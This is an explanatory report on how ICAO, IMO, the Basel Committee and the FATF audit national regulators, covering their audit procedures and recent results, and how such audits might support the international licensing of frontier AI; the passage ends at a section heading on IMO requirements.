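# International audits of national regulators: aviation, shipping, banking and money laundering, and their use for AI licensing

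## What does it mean to audit a national regulator against a shared standard?

A regulator audit is an outside examination of whether a state's laws and authorities meet a standard that states have agreed on. It covers the government's side of regulation: the statutes, the licensing offices, and the inspectors and their powers. Four international bodies carry out such audits. Two are United Nations agencies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which examines how states oversee aviation safety, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which covers ship safety and pollution from ships. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, compares national banking rules with its members' agreed minimum requirements. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, evaluates national systems for combating money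 laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Each body uses an agreed international text as the shared standard and reports where a state falls short of it.

### Two levels of oversight

Before an airline may carry paying passengers, the aviation authority of its home country examines its staff, aircraft and procedures and, if satisfied, issues an air operator certificate. The authority then monitors the airline for as long as it operates. ICAO publishes a manual for both tasks. The country where an aircraft is registered, often the same country, certifies the aircraft as airworthy and licenses the crew.

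The destination country does not repeat all this. The governing treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, usually called the Chicago Convention, which states signed in 1944 and the United Nations registered in 1948. Under Article 33, each state must recognise another state's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them equal or exceed the international minimum. The duty covers only these documents, so an airline still needs the destination state's permission under Article 6 to run a scheduled service.

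Officials at the destination airport can check that condition only in part. Article 16 lets them search a foreign aircraft and inspect its documents, but a pilot's licence looks the same whether the issuing authority tested the pilot rigorously or hardly at all. To find out, someone has to examine the authority itself. ICAO's auditors do this with a standard list of questions about a state's legislation, organisation, licensing, accident investigation and other duties. The state's effective implementation (EI) score is the percentage of applicable questions it has answered satisfactorily.

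ICAO audits the national authorities that oversee airlines. The Chicago Convention entered into force in 1947, but ICAO began regular, mandatory audits only in January 1999, in response to widespread concern about whether safety oversight around the world was adequate.

### Why states accept the check

Governments do not usually let foreigners assess their civil servants. They accept it in these fields mostly because a lax regulator in another country can harm them. An airliner that a careless authority has passed as airworthy may crash in another country. A poorly surveyed tanker may break up thousands of miles from its flag state, the country that registered it. IMO (2025) noted in the resolution that sets out its current audit rules that the benefits of its safety treaties "can only be fully achieved when all Parties carry out their obligations".

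Competition between countries is another reason for audits. Strict rules cost firms money, so a state that fully enforces them puts its own firms at a disadvantage against rivals from a state that does not, and its industry will complain. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the guide for its assessors, lists a level playing field for international banks, along with a resilient financial system, among the reasons for consistent rules. If banks in one country may hold less capital against the same loans, they can lend more cheaply, and supervisors elsewhere come under pressure to relax their own rules. An audit gives the stricter supervisors some evidence of whether the others are applying the shared standard.

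IMO also uses its audits to identify where technical assistance would do the most good, and ICAO says its own programme has a similar aim. For a small administration with few trained staff, this help may be the more attractive part of an audit.

### Deviations, findings and results

An invented example shows how the terms that recur in all four fields differ. Suppose the shared standard requires every aviation authority to inspect each airline's maintenance base once a year. One country, Northland, copied that requirement into its law ten years ago, but it employs two inspectors for forty airlines, and they have not visited most of the bases since. Another country, Southland, requires an inspection only every two years. But its inspectors arrive unannounced, receive the airlines' repair records every week, and ground aircraft when the records look wrong, so they find faults within days.

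A deviation is any gap between the shared standard and a state's rules or practice, whether or not the state has declared it. Northland deviates in its practice and Southland in the text of its law.

Technical compliance means having the required laws, institutions, powers and procedures on paper. Effectiveness is the extent to which they produce the intended results. Northland has full technical compliance on this point and almost no effectiveness, while Southland falls short on paper but does well in practice. The distinction comes from the money-laundering field, where FATF (2022) tells assessors to assess the two separately. The FATF used to concentrate on the laws, but according to its *Mutual Evaluations*, a description of the process, experience showed that having laws on the books was not enough, and effectiveness is now the main component of an evaluation.

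A notified difference is a deviation that a state has openly declared under a procedure the standard allows. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with an international standard, or deems it necessary to adopt a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not adopt the change has sixty days to give notice. ICAO's Council then informs all other states. Southland could use this procedure for its two-year interval. The notice would make the deviation public, but Southland would still not comply with the standard, and other states' duty to recognise its certificates would still depend on whether its requirements met the minimum. Article 38 covers practices as well as regulations, so Northland must also give notice, though a government is less likely to report that it does not enforce its own law.

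The Basel standards also leave some choices to national regulators. Assessors list the choices a country has made but do not grade them.

A finding is an auditor's recorded conclusion that a state does not meet a requirement. Northland's deviation may last for a decade without a finding because no auditor has come. The schemes also use the word somewhat differently. IMO requires objective evidence of non-compliance with a mandatory requirement for a finding, and it reports points about non-mandatory provisions as "observations". The Basel Committee also separates findings from observations, but its observations are mainly notes on special features of the national rules, given for context. A reader would therefore learn very little from comparing the number of findings in shipping with the number in banking.

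Materiality is how much a deviation matters, judged by its actual or likely effect rather than the number of clauses breached. Northland's failure to inspect is highly material, but Southland's longer interval probably is not. Where they can, Basel assessors estimate materiality by calculating how a deviation changes the ratios that a sample of banks report, and they consider its possible future effect as well as its present one. FATF assessors use the word more broadly to mean the relative weight of different sectors in a country's economy, so a gap in the rules for banks matters more where banks handle most of the money. ICAO's percentage is unweighted, since each applicable question counts once. ICAO handles the most serious cases separately by declaring a significant safety concern (SSC), a warning that a state's oversight failure poses an immediate safety risk. ICAO warns governments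 first, then flags the concern publicly if the state does not address it quickly.

Northland's and Southland's results would depend a good deal on the audit method. An assessor following the Basel handbook would pass Northland without comment, because the handbook confines the assessment to the rules and excludes the quality of supervision. Southland would be harder to judge. Basel assessors may disregard a difference in wording if the national rule achieves the same outcome, so they might accept the weekly records in place of the annual visit. If they treated the records as a separate and stricter rule, Southland would get no credit for them, because the Basel Committee does not let strictness in one area make up for a deviation in another. FATF-style assessors would rate Northland's law well and its results badly.

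After the audit, the state normally draws up a corrective action plan, a dated list of steps to fix the problems the audit found. The FATF also keeps a grey list, its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring for strategic deficiencies.

### Inspection and recognition

An audit of a regulator examines how a government oversees an industry, not the industry itself. ICAO states that its audits cover the legislation, resources and other capacities of governments, and do not cover airlines, airports or other operators. A significant safety concern means that the state is not overseeing its operators well enough for anyone to rely on that oversight. It does not show that a particular airline is unsafe, because a careful airline may operate under a negligent authority. A good audit result does not show that every airline is safe either, since a competent authority will occasionally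 license a bad one. ICAO refers passengers who want to know about individual airlines to the travel advisories of national or regional authorities.

Auditors sometimes need information from firms. In a Basel assessment, the sampled banks normally hold at least 60% of the assets of the banks subject to the standard, and the assessors may meet bankers without the national regulator present. They use what they learn to judge how much a deviation in the rules matters, not to check whether the banks comply.

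A state recognises a foreign licence when it decides to accept what another state's regulator has approved, and an audit only supplies evidence for that decision. When ICAO identifies a significant safety concern, it doesn't ground airlines itself but sends the technical details to all member states so that they can take whatever action they consider necessary. States can also recognise each other's licences without an audit, on trust or under a bilateral agreement, as they did in aviation for decades.

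### The four schemes compared

| | ICAO | IMO | Basel Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited party | State and its aviation authorities | State as flag, port and coastal state | Member jurisdiction and its bank regulators | Country and its responsible authorities |
| Shared standard | Annexes to the Chicago Convention | IMO treaties and their implementation code | Basel Framework | 40 Recommendations |
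| Legal footing | Treaty duty, with a memorandum on audits | Treaty duty, with a memorandum on each audit | Membership commitment | Membership commitment |
| Who audits | ICAO teams, including state nominees | State nominees whom IMO appoints | Experts from other members | Experts from other countries |
| Practice tested as well as rules? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as the main component |
| Form of result | Percentage score and findings | Findings and observations | Grades by topic and overall | Ratings for laws and for results |
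| Who may see it | Public scores; fuller detail for states | Member states; public with consent | Public | Public |

For shipping, the table does not show that, under the 2025 rules, IMO is to publish a graphic of each state's level of implementation even if the state withholds the full report.

The two schemes backed by a treaty are on some points less demanding than the FATF's, whose standards have no treaty of their own. An IMO audit cannot start until the state has signed a memorandum, and the state must agree to the members of the team. A country under FATF evaluation has no say in the choice of assessors, must prove that its system works, and has the report published on a public website. Membership gives the FATF leverage over governments that a treaty text alone does not provide.

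The auditors in all four schemes come largely from national authorities. ICAO relies on secondments and on candidates whom states nominate. This is partly because few people outside a maritime administration know how one works. Since officials are judging their counterparts, the schemes have rules to limit conflicts of interest. IMO requires its auditors to act independently of both their own state and the one under audit, and the Basel Committee keeps its assessment teams independent of the jurisdiction they assess.

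### The same problem in AI licensing

Under an AI licensing regime, a developer needs a national regulator's permission to train or deploy the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. The regulator might require tests for dangerous capabilities or protection against theft of the model, and could refuse or withdraw a licence if the developer failed to satisfy it. If several states promised to license frontier AI to common minimum criteria, each would rely on the others' regulators, much as an airport relies on the authority that licensed a foreign pilot. A licence alone would not show whether the regulator had examined the model or had the staff to do so.

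The reasons for checking national regulators also apply to AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that the use of AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse can cross borders, so national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home. They add that the geopolitical benefits of AI development may make states reluctant to regulate adequately. A government that hoped to attract developers could keep the agreed criteria in its law but tell its licensing office to apply them loosely, as happened in Northland through neglect. Other governments would need some way to check the licensing office's work. Ho and colleagues name ICAO, IMO and the FATF as precedents for monitoring jurisdictions, which is more intrusive than self-reporting by states but less intrusive than international inspection of data centres.

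## How are aviation regulators audited, and what has been found?

ICAO audits aviation regulators through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The Annexes to the Chicago Convention contain ICAO's technical standards. When the programme began in January 1999, it covered three Annexes, on personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO widened the audits to all the safety-related Annexes, which added accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. It then carried out about 40 audits a year until the end of 2010, and every member state had to host at least one in that time.

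In January 2013, after a two-year transition, ICAO replaced the fixed cycle with a continuous monitoring approach. States report information through a website year-round, ICAO decides where to send auditors partly on the basis of risk, and some of its checks cover only part of a state's system. ICAO expected this to make better use of its resources and to spare states repeated audits. The drawback is that some results are now old, and ICAO is considering what to do about them.

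### The eight critical elements

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system. In plain words, a state needs:

1. an aviation law that gives the regulator its powers, including access to aircraft, premises and records
2. detailed regulations that turn the Annexes into national rules
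3. authorities with defined tasks, enough qualified people and enough money
4. minimum qualifications and regular training for technical staff, such as inspectors
5. manuals, equipment and up-to-date safety information for those staff, and guidance for the industry
6. a documented procedure for checking people and companies before they receive a licence, certificate or approval
7. continuing surveillance of everyone who holds one, through planned inspections and audits
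8. a process for getting safety problems fixed in good time, with penalties if necessary.

ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 "establishment" and elements 6 to 8 "implementation". This division only roughly matches the one between technical compliance and effectiveness. Element 3 requires a state to employ enough people, not just pass a law. An authority could do well on elements 6 to 8 by inspecting on schedule and following up the faults it found, even if its inspectors regularly missed the most dangerous ones.

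### An audit from start to finish

When ICAO plans each year's audits, it considers each state's earlier results, amount of aviation and progress in fixing known problems, and it tries to balance regions. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) also lists outside sources that may help it choose, including accident data from the Flight Safety Foundation, inspections of parked aircraft by American and European officials, and airline audits by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body.

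South Africa objected to ICAO's use of outside data in *Safety Data and Information from External Stakeholders in Support of USOAP CMA* (2025), a paper it presented to the ICAO Assembly, the meeting of all member states. Not every state has airlines that fly to Europe or belong to IATA, so these sources cover some states much better than others. South Africa wanted ICAO to judge a state's oversight only by ICAO's own audits. ICAO's data procedures partly meet this objection, because information collected for monitoring can influence which states ICAO visits and what it examines there, but cannot change a state's score.

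Before a visit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity and assesses itself online against ICAO's standard questions, attaching evidence. ICAO uses these answers to prepare the audit and decide its scope, but does not verify them when they come in.

ICAO calls the standard questions "protocol questions". The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790, each belonging to one critical element and one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. One question is whether the state provides periodic flight inspections for radio navigation aids, the ground beacons that guide aircraft. *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation by Singh, the deputy director of ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, reproduces the instructions for this question. Auditors must review the state's regulations and procedures on flight inspection and then verify the inspection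 reports, so a state that had copied the requirement into its law but never flown the inspections would fail the question.

The length of the visit and the size of the team depend on how complex aviation is in the country. Nepal's audit in April 2022 lasted 13 days, and the US audit in July 2024 lasted 15. ICAO can audit the documents alone if security conditions rule out a visit or the country has very little aviation, but this does not produce a score.

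The state has to show that it complies. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence, ICAO issues a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". The question keeps that mark until the state has resolved every deficiency that the finding describes. The state receives a draft report and has 45 days to comment on the findings.

ICAO may issue a finding against a state for breaking a binding rule, but also for not applying ICAO guidance or general good practice in the industry. New Zealand, Australia and Canada criticised this in a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly. They argued that auditors evaluate states against guidance in the same way as against Standards, even though guidance does not go through the same scrutiny and formal adoption. They would prefer ICAO to separate the two more clearly, as it does in its audits of aviation security. Until it does, the score is better read as a measure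 of how complete a state's oversight system is than as a measure of compliance with the treaty.

The state must answer each finding with a corrective action plan. According to Singh, a good plan covers every part of the finding and sets out the work step by step, with realistic dates and the names of those responsible. ICAO accepts the plan or asks the state to improve it, and then follows progress online.

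When the state reports that it has finished, ICAO checks the evidence. It can check laws, regulations and written procedures from its headquarters, but for most questions about actual practice it sends a team on what it calls a coordinated validation mission. Armenia, for example, had a full audit in January and February 2024 and a validation mission that August. The question counts as satisfactory, and the state's score goes up, only after ICAO has verified the evidence.

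Small states may hand some of this work to a shared regional body. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority oversees aviation for several island states, and ICAO sent its validation missions for five of them to that authority. However, each state remains responsible for its own oversight and needs staff who can deal with the regional body and use its information.

### The score

The formula for the effective implementation score (EI) is:

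EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to Northland, the invented country with strict laws and two inspectors, because it has no aircraft manufacturers and lacks some other activities. The auditors are satisfied on 490 of the remaining 700, so Northland's EI is 490 ÷ 700 × 100 = 70%. Each question counts for about 0.14 percentage points, and Northland would have to close 35 findings to reach 75%.

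ICAO also calculates the score separately for each element and subject area. Say that 400 of Northland's questions concern establishment (what it has set up) and 300 concern implementation (what it does). If it passes 340 of the establishment questions and 150 of the implementation questions, it scores 85% and 50% respectively, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score of 70%. Northland could also raise its total by rewriting manuals, which is much easier than hiring inspectors, and an updated manual could earn as many points as a working inspection programme.

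For these reasons ICAO shows governments two further scores. One covers only the implementation elements. The other covers "priority" questions, which significantly affect flight safety, and ICAO regards a low score here as a sign that a state needs to act urgently.

### Significant safety concerns

ICAO declares a significant safety concern (SSC) when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements set by the state and by the Annexes, and the result is an immediate risk to international aviation. An SSC does not depend on the state's score. A state may fail half the questions without having an SSC, for instance because its laws are out of date and its training records incomplete, while a state that scores 90% may have one because of a single approval it should have suspended.

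ICAO's Council approved the procedure for handling significant safety concerns (SSCs) in 2006. An audit team that finds evidence of an SSC tells the state immediately, and an ICAO committee has 15 days to confirm or dismiss it. If the committee confirms it, the state has another 15 days to respond. If the state's immediate measures remove the danger, the process ends. Otherwise ICAO informs the other member states, and if the SSC is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO publishes it on its website. When the state reports that it has solved the problem, the committee reviews the evidence, and ICAO can send a validation mission to check the corrective action on site. Once the committee is satisfied, ICAO immediately removes the notice.

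ICAO can also identify a significant safety concern (SSC) between audits. It may send a state a mandatory information request. If the state does not reply fully and on time, ICAO may issue a finding, or an SSC if the facts justify one.

Singh describes several cases without naming the states. One state's rules required flight inspections of every instrument landing system at least every six months and of other beacons once a year, but nobody had calibrated the beacons at two airports since 2019. Another state kept all its beacons for international flights in service even though its own safety unit had repeatedly warned that inspections were overdue. A third had published approach procedures (the set paths that pilots follow down to a runway in poor visibility) that a foreign airline had designed in 2013. The airline strongly advised the authority to survey the obstacles around the airport,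 but the authority never did.

All these states had the relevant requirement in their regulations, so an audit of the legal texts alone would have found little wrong. In most cases, ICAO first recommended suspending the beacons or approach procedures until the state had checked them.

According to ICAO (2025), auditors identified eleven significant safety concerns (SSCs) from 2022 to 2024, and states resolved five. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, including one from 2018. They were in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Singh also counts nine unresolved SSCs, eight of them in air navigation services, and seven of those eight concerned the design of flight procedures. Few of the open cases therefore concerned the supervision of airlines, which is probably what most passengers would think a safety concern meant.

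### Results from 2022 to 2024

Across the 159 states compared in ICAO's triennial report, the average EI rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. ICAO's 2025 Assembly paper gives an average of 67.71% for the same date. ICAO does not explain the difference, but the lower figure probably covers all 187 states it has ever audited, including 28 with no audit or validation since the move to continuous monitoring. If so, those 28 states average about 62%.

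Scores also vary widely around the average. In the Assembly paper, 133 of the 187 audited states have an EI of 60% or more, and over a quarter are below that level. ICAO counts 86 states at 75% or higher.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. Authorities and resources | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
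| 5. Guidance, tools and information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States score highest on passing laws (78.3%) and much lower on monitoring licence holders (63.1%) and getting problems fixed (57.1%). The gap has also grown, because the five establishment elements gained an average of 9.6 percentage points over the decade and the three implementation elements only 3.7. Some of the change may come from amendments to the audit questions, since ICAO recalculates the scores after each amendment, but these probably do not explain the whole pattern.

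The contrast is sharpest in western and central Africa, where states scored 82.6% for legislation in 2024 but 35.7% for resolving safety issues. States in Europe and the North Atlantic scored 84.5% and 70.5%. Between 2014 and 2024, all three implementation scores fell in South America and in the region covering North America, Central America and the Caribbean. The largest drop was in the latter region, where the score for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% to 56.6%.

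Airworthiness was the highest-scoring subject area, at 82.5%, and accident investigation the lowest, at 56.1%. ICAO notes that accident investigation, like air navigation services and aerodromes, was added to the programme six years after the other areas, which may have lowered its score. But only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and fewer than a quarter have properly implemented a full training programme for their investigators.

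ICAO also reports how many states fall short on particular duties:

- 45% do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff.
- 35% have no effective way of making sure that each oversight authority has enough money.
- 45% have not finished putting in place a comprehensive programme for the surveillance of airlines.
- About 40% have no working procedure for graduated enforcement, such as fines, restrictions or suspensions, against airlines that do not correct faults in time.
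- 80% have difficulty identifying their significant differences from ICAO's standards and publishing them for pilots and airlines.

Because there is no partial credit, the 45% includes many states that inspect their airlines but have gaps in their inspection programme. For example, ICAO's complaints about the licensing of training schools include irregular inspection intervals and poor records as well as missing inspections.

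Airports get less attention from regulators than airlines do. About 63% of states have not ensured that their aerodrome regulators have enough staff, and about 60% have no formal surveillance programme for aerodrome operators. In 49% of states, the regulator lacks real authority to make the air navigation provider fix a safety problem. The same management sometimes runs both the regulator and the air traffic control service, so the regulator has to supervise its own colleagues.

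ICAO's auditors have also noticed that air navigation regulators often model their guidance for inspectors on the audit's protocol questions. The resulting checklists match the audit but don't make clear what inspectors should verify, how, or what result to expect. Any audit that relies on a published list of questions can have this problem, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores for manuals and procedures.

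### Differences that states declare

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires states to notify ICAO of differences between their own practices and ICAO's standards. Auditors examine whether each state has a working system for finding these differences, and in 2022–2024 just over 60% of audited states had one.

States can enter differences in ICAO's online system, standard by standard. About 43% of states used it in that period. An entry is preliminary and does not count as the official notification under Article 38. ICAO compiles the entries that states confirm into a list for other governments, but this list leaves out differences notified on paper, so a government that looks up another state online may not see all of its differences.

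Annex 15 separately requires each state to list its significant differences from the standards in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official manual that pilots and airlines depend on for flying in that country. This duty gives 80% of states difficulty. They have to compare their rules and actual practice with the text of each standard, then judge which differences matter to someone flying there. This takes staff who know both the standards and the national system well, and a small authority may have none.

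An empty list of differences is therefore weak evidence that a state complies, because the state may not have compared its rules with the Annexes. A long list may come from a conscientious authority. Other regulators can learn from notified differences about the deviations that a state knows of and admits, but they need audits to find the rest.

### Old results and the 2026 review

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. The six it had never audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Afghanistan and Iraq had received only audits of their documents.

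Almost every state has had an audit, but not necessarily a recent one. ICAO completed 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, or twelve a year. At that rate it would need about 16 years to audit every member once. Validation missions and partial audits help keep scores current, but a validation mission concentrates on problems ICAO already knows about, so it would not normally reveal that an authority had lost half its inspectors since the last full audit.

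ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports 20 activities, seven postponed activities, 2,862 new findings and 985 closed findings for 2025. ICAO opened nearly three findings for each one it closed, though the closed findings may date from earlier years, since states often take years to correct a deficiency.

In the same issue, Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the programme in early 2026, says there is a clear need to explore "time thresholds" for audit results past a certain age. ICAO has made no formal decision, and Simitcioglu does not say how long a result should last or what would replace it. A time limit would stop governments from relying on scores from long ago, but it would also create work. If results lapsed after ten years and only a full audit could renew them, ICAO would need to do about 19 full audits a year, over 50% more than its annual rate from 2022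 to 2024.

ICAO's audit programme is short of staff. At the end of 2024 its roster had 114 auditors and experts, many of them on short loans from states. In a 2025 paper on the programme's future, ICAO reported that it was losing experienced staff to retirement and that the budget limited new hiring. It proposed a 15% increase in staff costs for 2026 to 2028.

The 2025 Assembly called for the audits to become more evidence-based and more focused on results. ICAO's *Insight* (2025) reports that the Assembly also told ICAO to analyse why some states score low or cannot sustain good scores. In 2026 ICAO set up a study group with members from 13 states and three regional bodies. The group is to meet between September 2026 and May 2027, and its tasks include finding a more efficient method based on data and outcomes, making the audits more useful to small states and reconsidering the deadlines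 for corrective action.

New Zealand, Australia and Canada had asked for an expert group of this kind. They consider the present method too prescriptive because it can hold a state to a procedure that does not suit its geography or level of risk. They accept that some states prefer detailed questions and that any new method must keep a common baseline. An audit of outcomes would also leave more to the auditor's judgment, so two teams might judge similar countries differently.

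On 1 August 2026 ICAO brought in new questions about how regulators oversee safety management systems, the procedures by which airlines and other companies identify and control their own risks. Auditors still mark each answer satisfactory or not, but they are supposed to base the mark on how well the arrangements work. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors for this, with case studies in which they practised telling a process that exists only on paper from one that people use.

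## How are maritime administrations audited, and what has been found?

Shipping adopted compulsory audits 17 years after aviation. IMO first ran a voluntary audit scheme for states. It started in 2005, according to IMO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Scheme* (2015), though IMO now usually gives the year as 2006. IMO reviewed 59 of these audits while working out how to compare results across countries. The volunteers were probably not typical, since a government that expected a bad result did not have to apply.

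To make the audits compulsory, IMO's members had to amend the shipping treaties one by one. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* lists these treaties. The main ones are the conventions on safety of life at sea (SOLAS), pollution from ships (MARPOL), and the training and certification of seafarers (STCW). Others cover collisions, tonnage and how deeply a ship may be loaded. Most of the amendments took effect on 1 January 2016. Since then, any state that belongs to these treaties has had to let IMO audit it and has had to act on the findings. The audit covers only treaties that are in force for that state, so two states may face different requirements.

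### The III Code

The standard for the audits is the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, known as the III Code after its initials. The technical rules for ships are in the treaties. The III Code sets out what a government needs in order to apply them. Its first part covers matters common to all states, such as legislation, record-keeping and reporting to IMO. The other parts cover the three roles a state can have:

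- A flag state registers ships. It has to survey them, issue their safety certificates, certify their crews, investigate accidents and penalise violations.
- A port state receives foreign ships. It inspects them, provides facilities for their waste and oversees dangerous cargo.
- A coastal state provides services to ships that pass its shores, including weather warnings, search and rescue, charts, and lighthouses and buoys.

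Most countries with a coastline have all three roles. A landlocked country can still be a flag state.

Few flag states survey all their own ships, which may trade for years without visiting the country that registered them. Most delegate the work to recognized organizations, private bodies that survey ships and issue certificates on a government's behalf. The Cayman Islands, a British territory with its own ship register, has appointed six: the American Bureau of Shipping, Bureau Veritas, DNV, Lloyd's Register, Class NK and RINA. The III Code requires flag states to give these organizations technical instructions, which the Cayman Islands does in a notice to the organizations' surveyors.

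The flag state remains responsible for the surveys it delegates to recognized organizations. IMO's auditors examine how the state chooses, authorises and monitors these organizations, but do not audit them. If a government never checks these organizations' work, the auditors can report the lack of supervision, but they will not find out whether the surveys were any good.

### From the memorandum to the follow-up

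IMO revised its procedure in December 2025 but kept the main steps. Under the new rules, IMO gives a state at least 18 months' notice of an audit. A state may ask for a postponement only in extraordinary circumstances, and IMO's Council decides whether to grant it.

The state and IMO's Secretary-General then sign a memorandum of cooperation, which lists the treaties the audit will cover and each side's duties. IMO pays for the team's journey to the country, and the state pays for transport within it. Under the model text, the state can suspend or cancel the memorandum with one month's notice, but it would still have a treaty duty to accept an audit.

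Before the visit, the state fills in a questionnaire about its organisation and methods. IMO asks, for example, how many surveyors, port inspectors and accident investigators the state employs, where they work, and how the state can withdraw a seafarer's certificate.

During the visit, the auditors interview staff, read files and watch some of the administration's work, accompanied by an official from the area under audit. The auditors can ask to observe an operation, but the state need not arrange one that isn't already scheduled, so they may see only the paperwork if no surveys or inspections are due that week.

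Suppose Northland, the invented country from the aviation examples, also registers ships. An auditor discovers that the government has never checked the work of its recognized organizations. Supervising them is mandatory, so this is a finding. The auditor also learns that Northland has no overall maritime strategy. The III Code recommends one but doesn't require it, so this would normally be an observation. Northland has to plan a correction for the finding, but it can choose whether to act on the observation.

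The auditors discuss possible findings with the officials concerned during the audit and present them all at a closing meeting. If the two sides cannot resolve a disagreement, IMO attaches both opinions to the final report.

The state has 90 days from receiving the agreed interim report to submit its corrective action plan, and it should finish the corrections within three years of the end of the audit. IMO follows up within three to four years of the audit, normally by checking documents. It considers a visit or a remote audit if the documents don't show whether a correction is working. ICAO sends a team to check most corrections to what a state does in practice. Documents can confirm that a state has passed a missing law, but they are less reliable evidence of how it carries out inspections, because an administration can send IMO an inspection plan that its staff do not follow.

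Between the audit and the follow-up, the state reports on its own progress. IMO passes these reports to other members without validating them.

### Results of the first cycle

IMO's secretariat summarises the results in consolidated reports, the first four of which cover 68 audits from 2016 to 2019. When it analysed the first report, which covers 18 audits, it identified five main areas where problems recurred. Such an analysis shows which problems are common but not how dangerous they are, because a late report to IMO and a fleet that nobody inspects can each count as one finding.

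The secretariat has since extended the analysis. According to IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)*, the May 2024 version covered 82 audits up to 2022. The latest version covers 112 audits up to 2024, and an IMO sub-committee discussed it in July 2026.

According to Bureau Veritas' *III 12 Summary Report* (2026), which gives the main results of the latest version, implementation and enforcement account for the largest share of the problems in all three roles. Problems also recur in improvement (whether an administration reviews and corrects its own work), strategy, and the delegation of authority to recognized organizations. Bureau Veritas is itself a recognized organization, so the audits examine how governments supervise its work.

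The provisions that states most often failed to meet include the opening articles of SOLAS and MARPOL, in which states promise to give effect to the whole convention. Auditors tend to cite these articles when a state has not passed the laws it needs to do this. States also often failed to send information to IMO as STCW requires.

The latest analysis has five main areas, as the first one did. This is only weak evidence that the pattern has held, because the 112 audits include the original 18.

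Of the enforcement problems, 52% came from having no enforcement measures at all, 17.4% from ineffective control and monitoring programmes, and 14.2% from a lack of qualified and trained staff. More inspectors would therefore solve only part of the problem, because many states have not yet set up enforcement measures for them to use.

IMO has some evidence from outside the audits on how well states carry out particular duties. Flag states have to investigate serious accidents, and Bureau Veritas reports that 34 of the 59 investigation reports IMO reviewed for its July 2026 meeting met the quality criteria. The other 25 had missing or inadequate information, such as a weak analysis of causes. Port states have to provide adequate facilities for ships' waste. Flag states complained of inadequate facilities 13 times in 2025, and port states replied to five of the complaints (38%), compared with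 79% the year before. Only four countries reported any cases, and the Marshall Islands reported nine of the 13, so most cases probably went unreported.

### Why the laws are late

The problems with legislation come partly from how states amend the treaties. Ship technology changes quickly, and if every government had to ratify every amendment, new rules could take decades to enter into force. The main conventions therefore use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

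For most of the technical rules in SOLAS, an amendment is blocked only if objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, and never less than one. If the amendment is not blocked, it enters into force six months after that period ends and binds every party that has not objected.

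A government can thus acquire a new obligation by doing nothing. In many countries, however, a treaty rule has no effect on shipowners until parliament or a ministry puts it into national law. If Northland has one lawyer who understands shipping, and each amendment takes three years to draft and pass, the next amendments will arrive before the lawyer has finished. Northland will then deviate from the treaty without having decided to. IMO therefore asks states in its questionnaire how they deal with tacit amendments and whether they have a simplified procedure for them, such as letting a minister update the technical rules without a new act of parliament.

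States in this position have fewer options than they would in aviation. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a government declare a difference whenever it cannot comply with a standard. SOLAS lets a government object to an amendment before it takes effect, but has no equally general procedure for declaring a difference afterwards, so a state that misses the deadline has to catch up or remain in breach.

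The secretariat groups the causes of the audit findings into four areas. The table gives one leading cause for each area, taken from Bureau Veritas' summary. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so they are presumably shares within each area.

| Area | Leading cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | No policy in place | 60.1% |
| Legislation | No national provisions | 54.5% |
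| Implementation | Lack of technical capability | 47.5% |
| Management | Lack of resources | 33.3% |

The audited states identify these root causes themselves, for every finding, and the secretariat summarises their answers. Officials know their own administration better than a visiting team does, but they have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Reporting a staff shortage may help them get a larger budget or technical assistance, while few governments would write that they had decided not to enforce a rule because shipowners disliked it. Some answers also do little more than repeat the finding, such as saying that a law is missing because there are no national provisions.

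IMO also uses the analysis to examine its own rules, since a provision that many states fail to apply may be badly written. It recently considered the STCW regulation on fitness for duty, which sets minimum rest periods for crews. It concluded that the regulation did not meet the criteria for a formal review, and proposed raising awareness of it and helping states apply it.

### Requirements left "to the satisfaction of the Administration"

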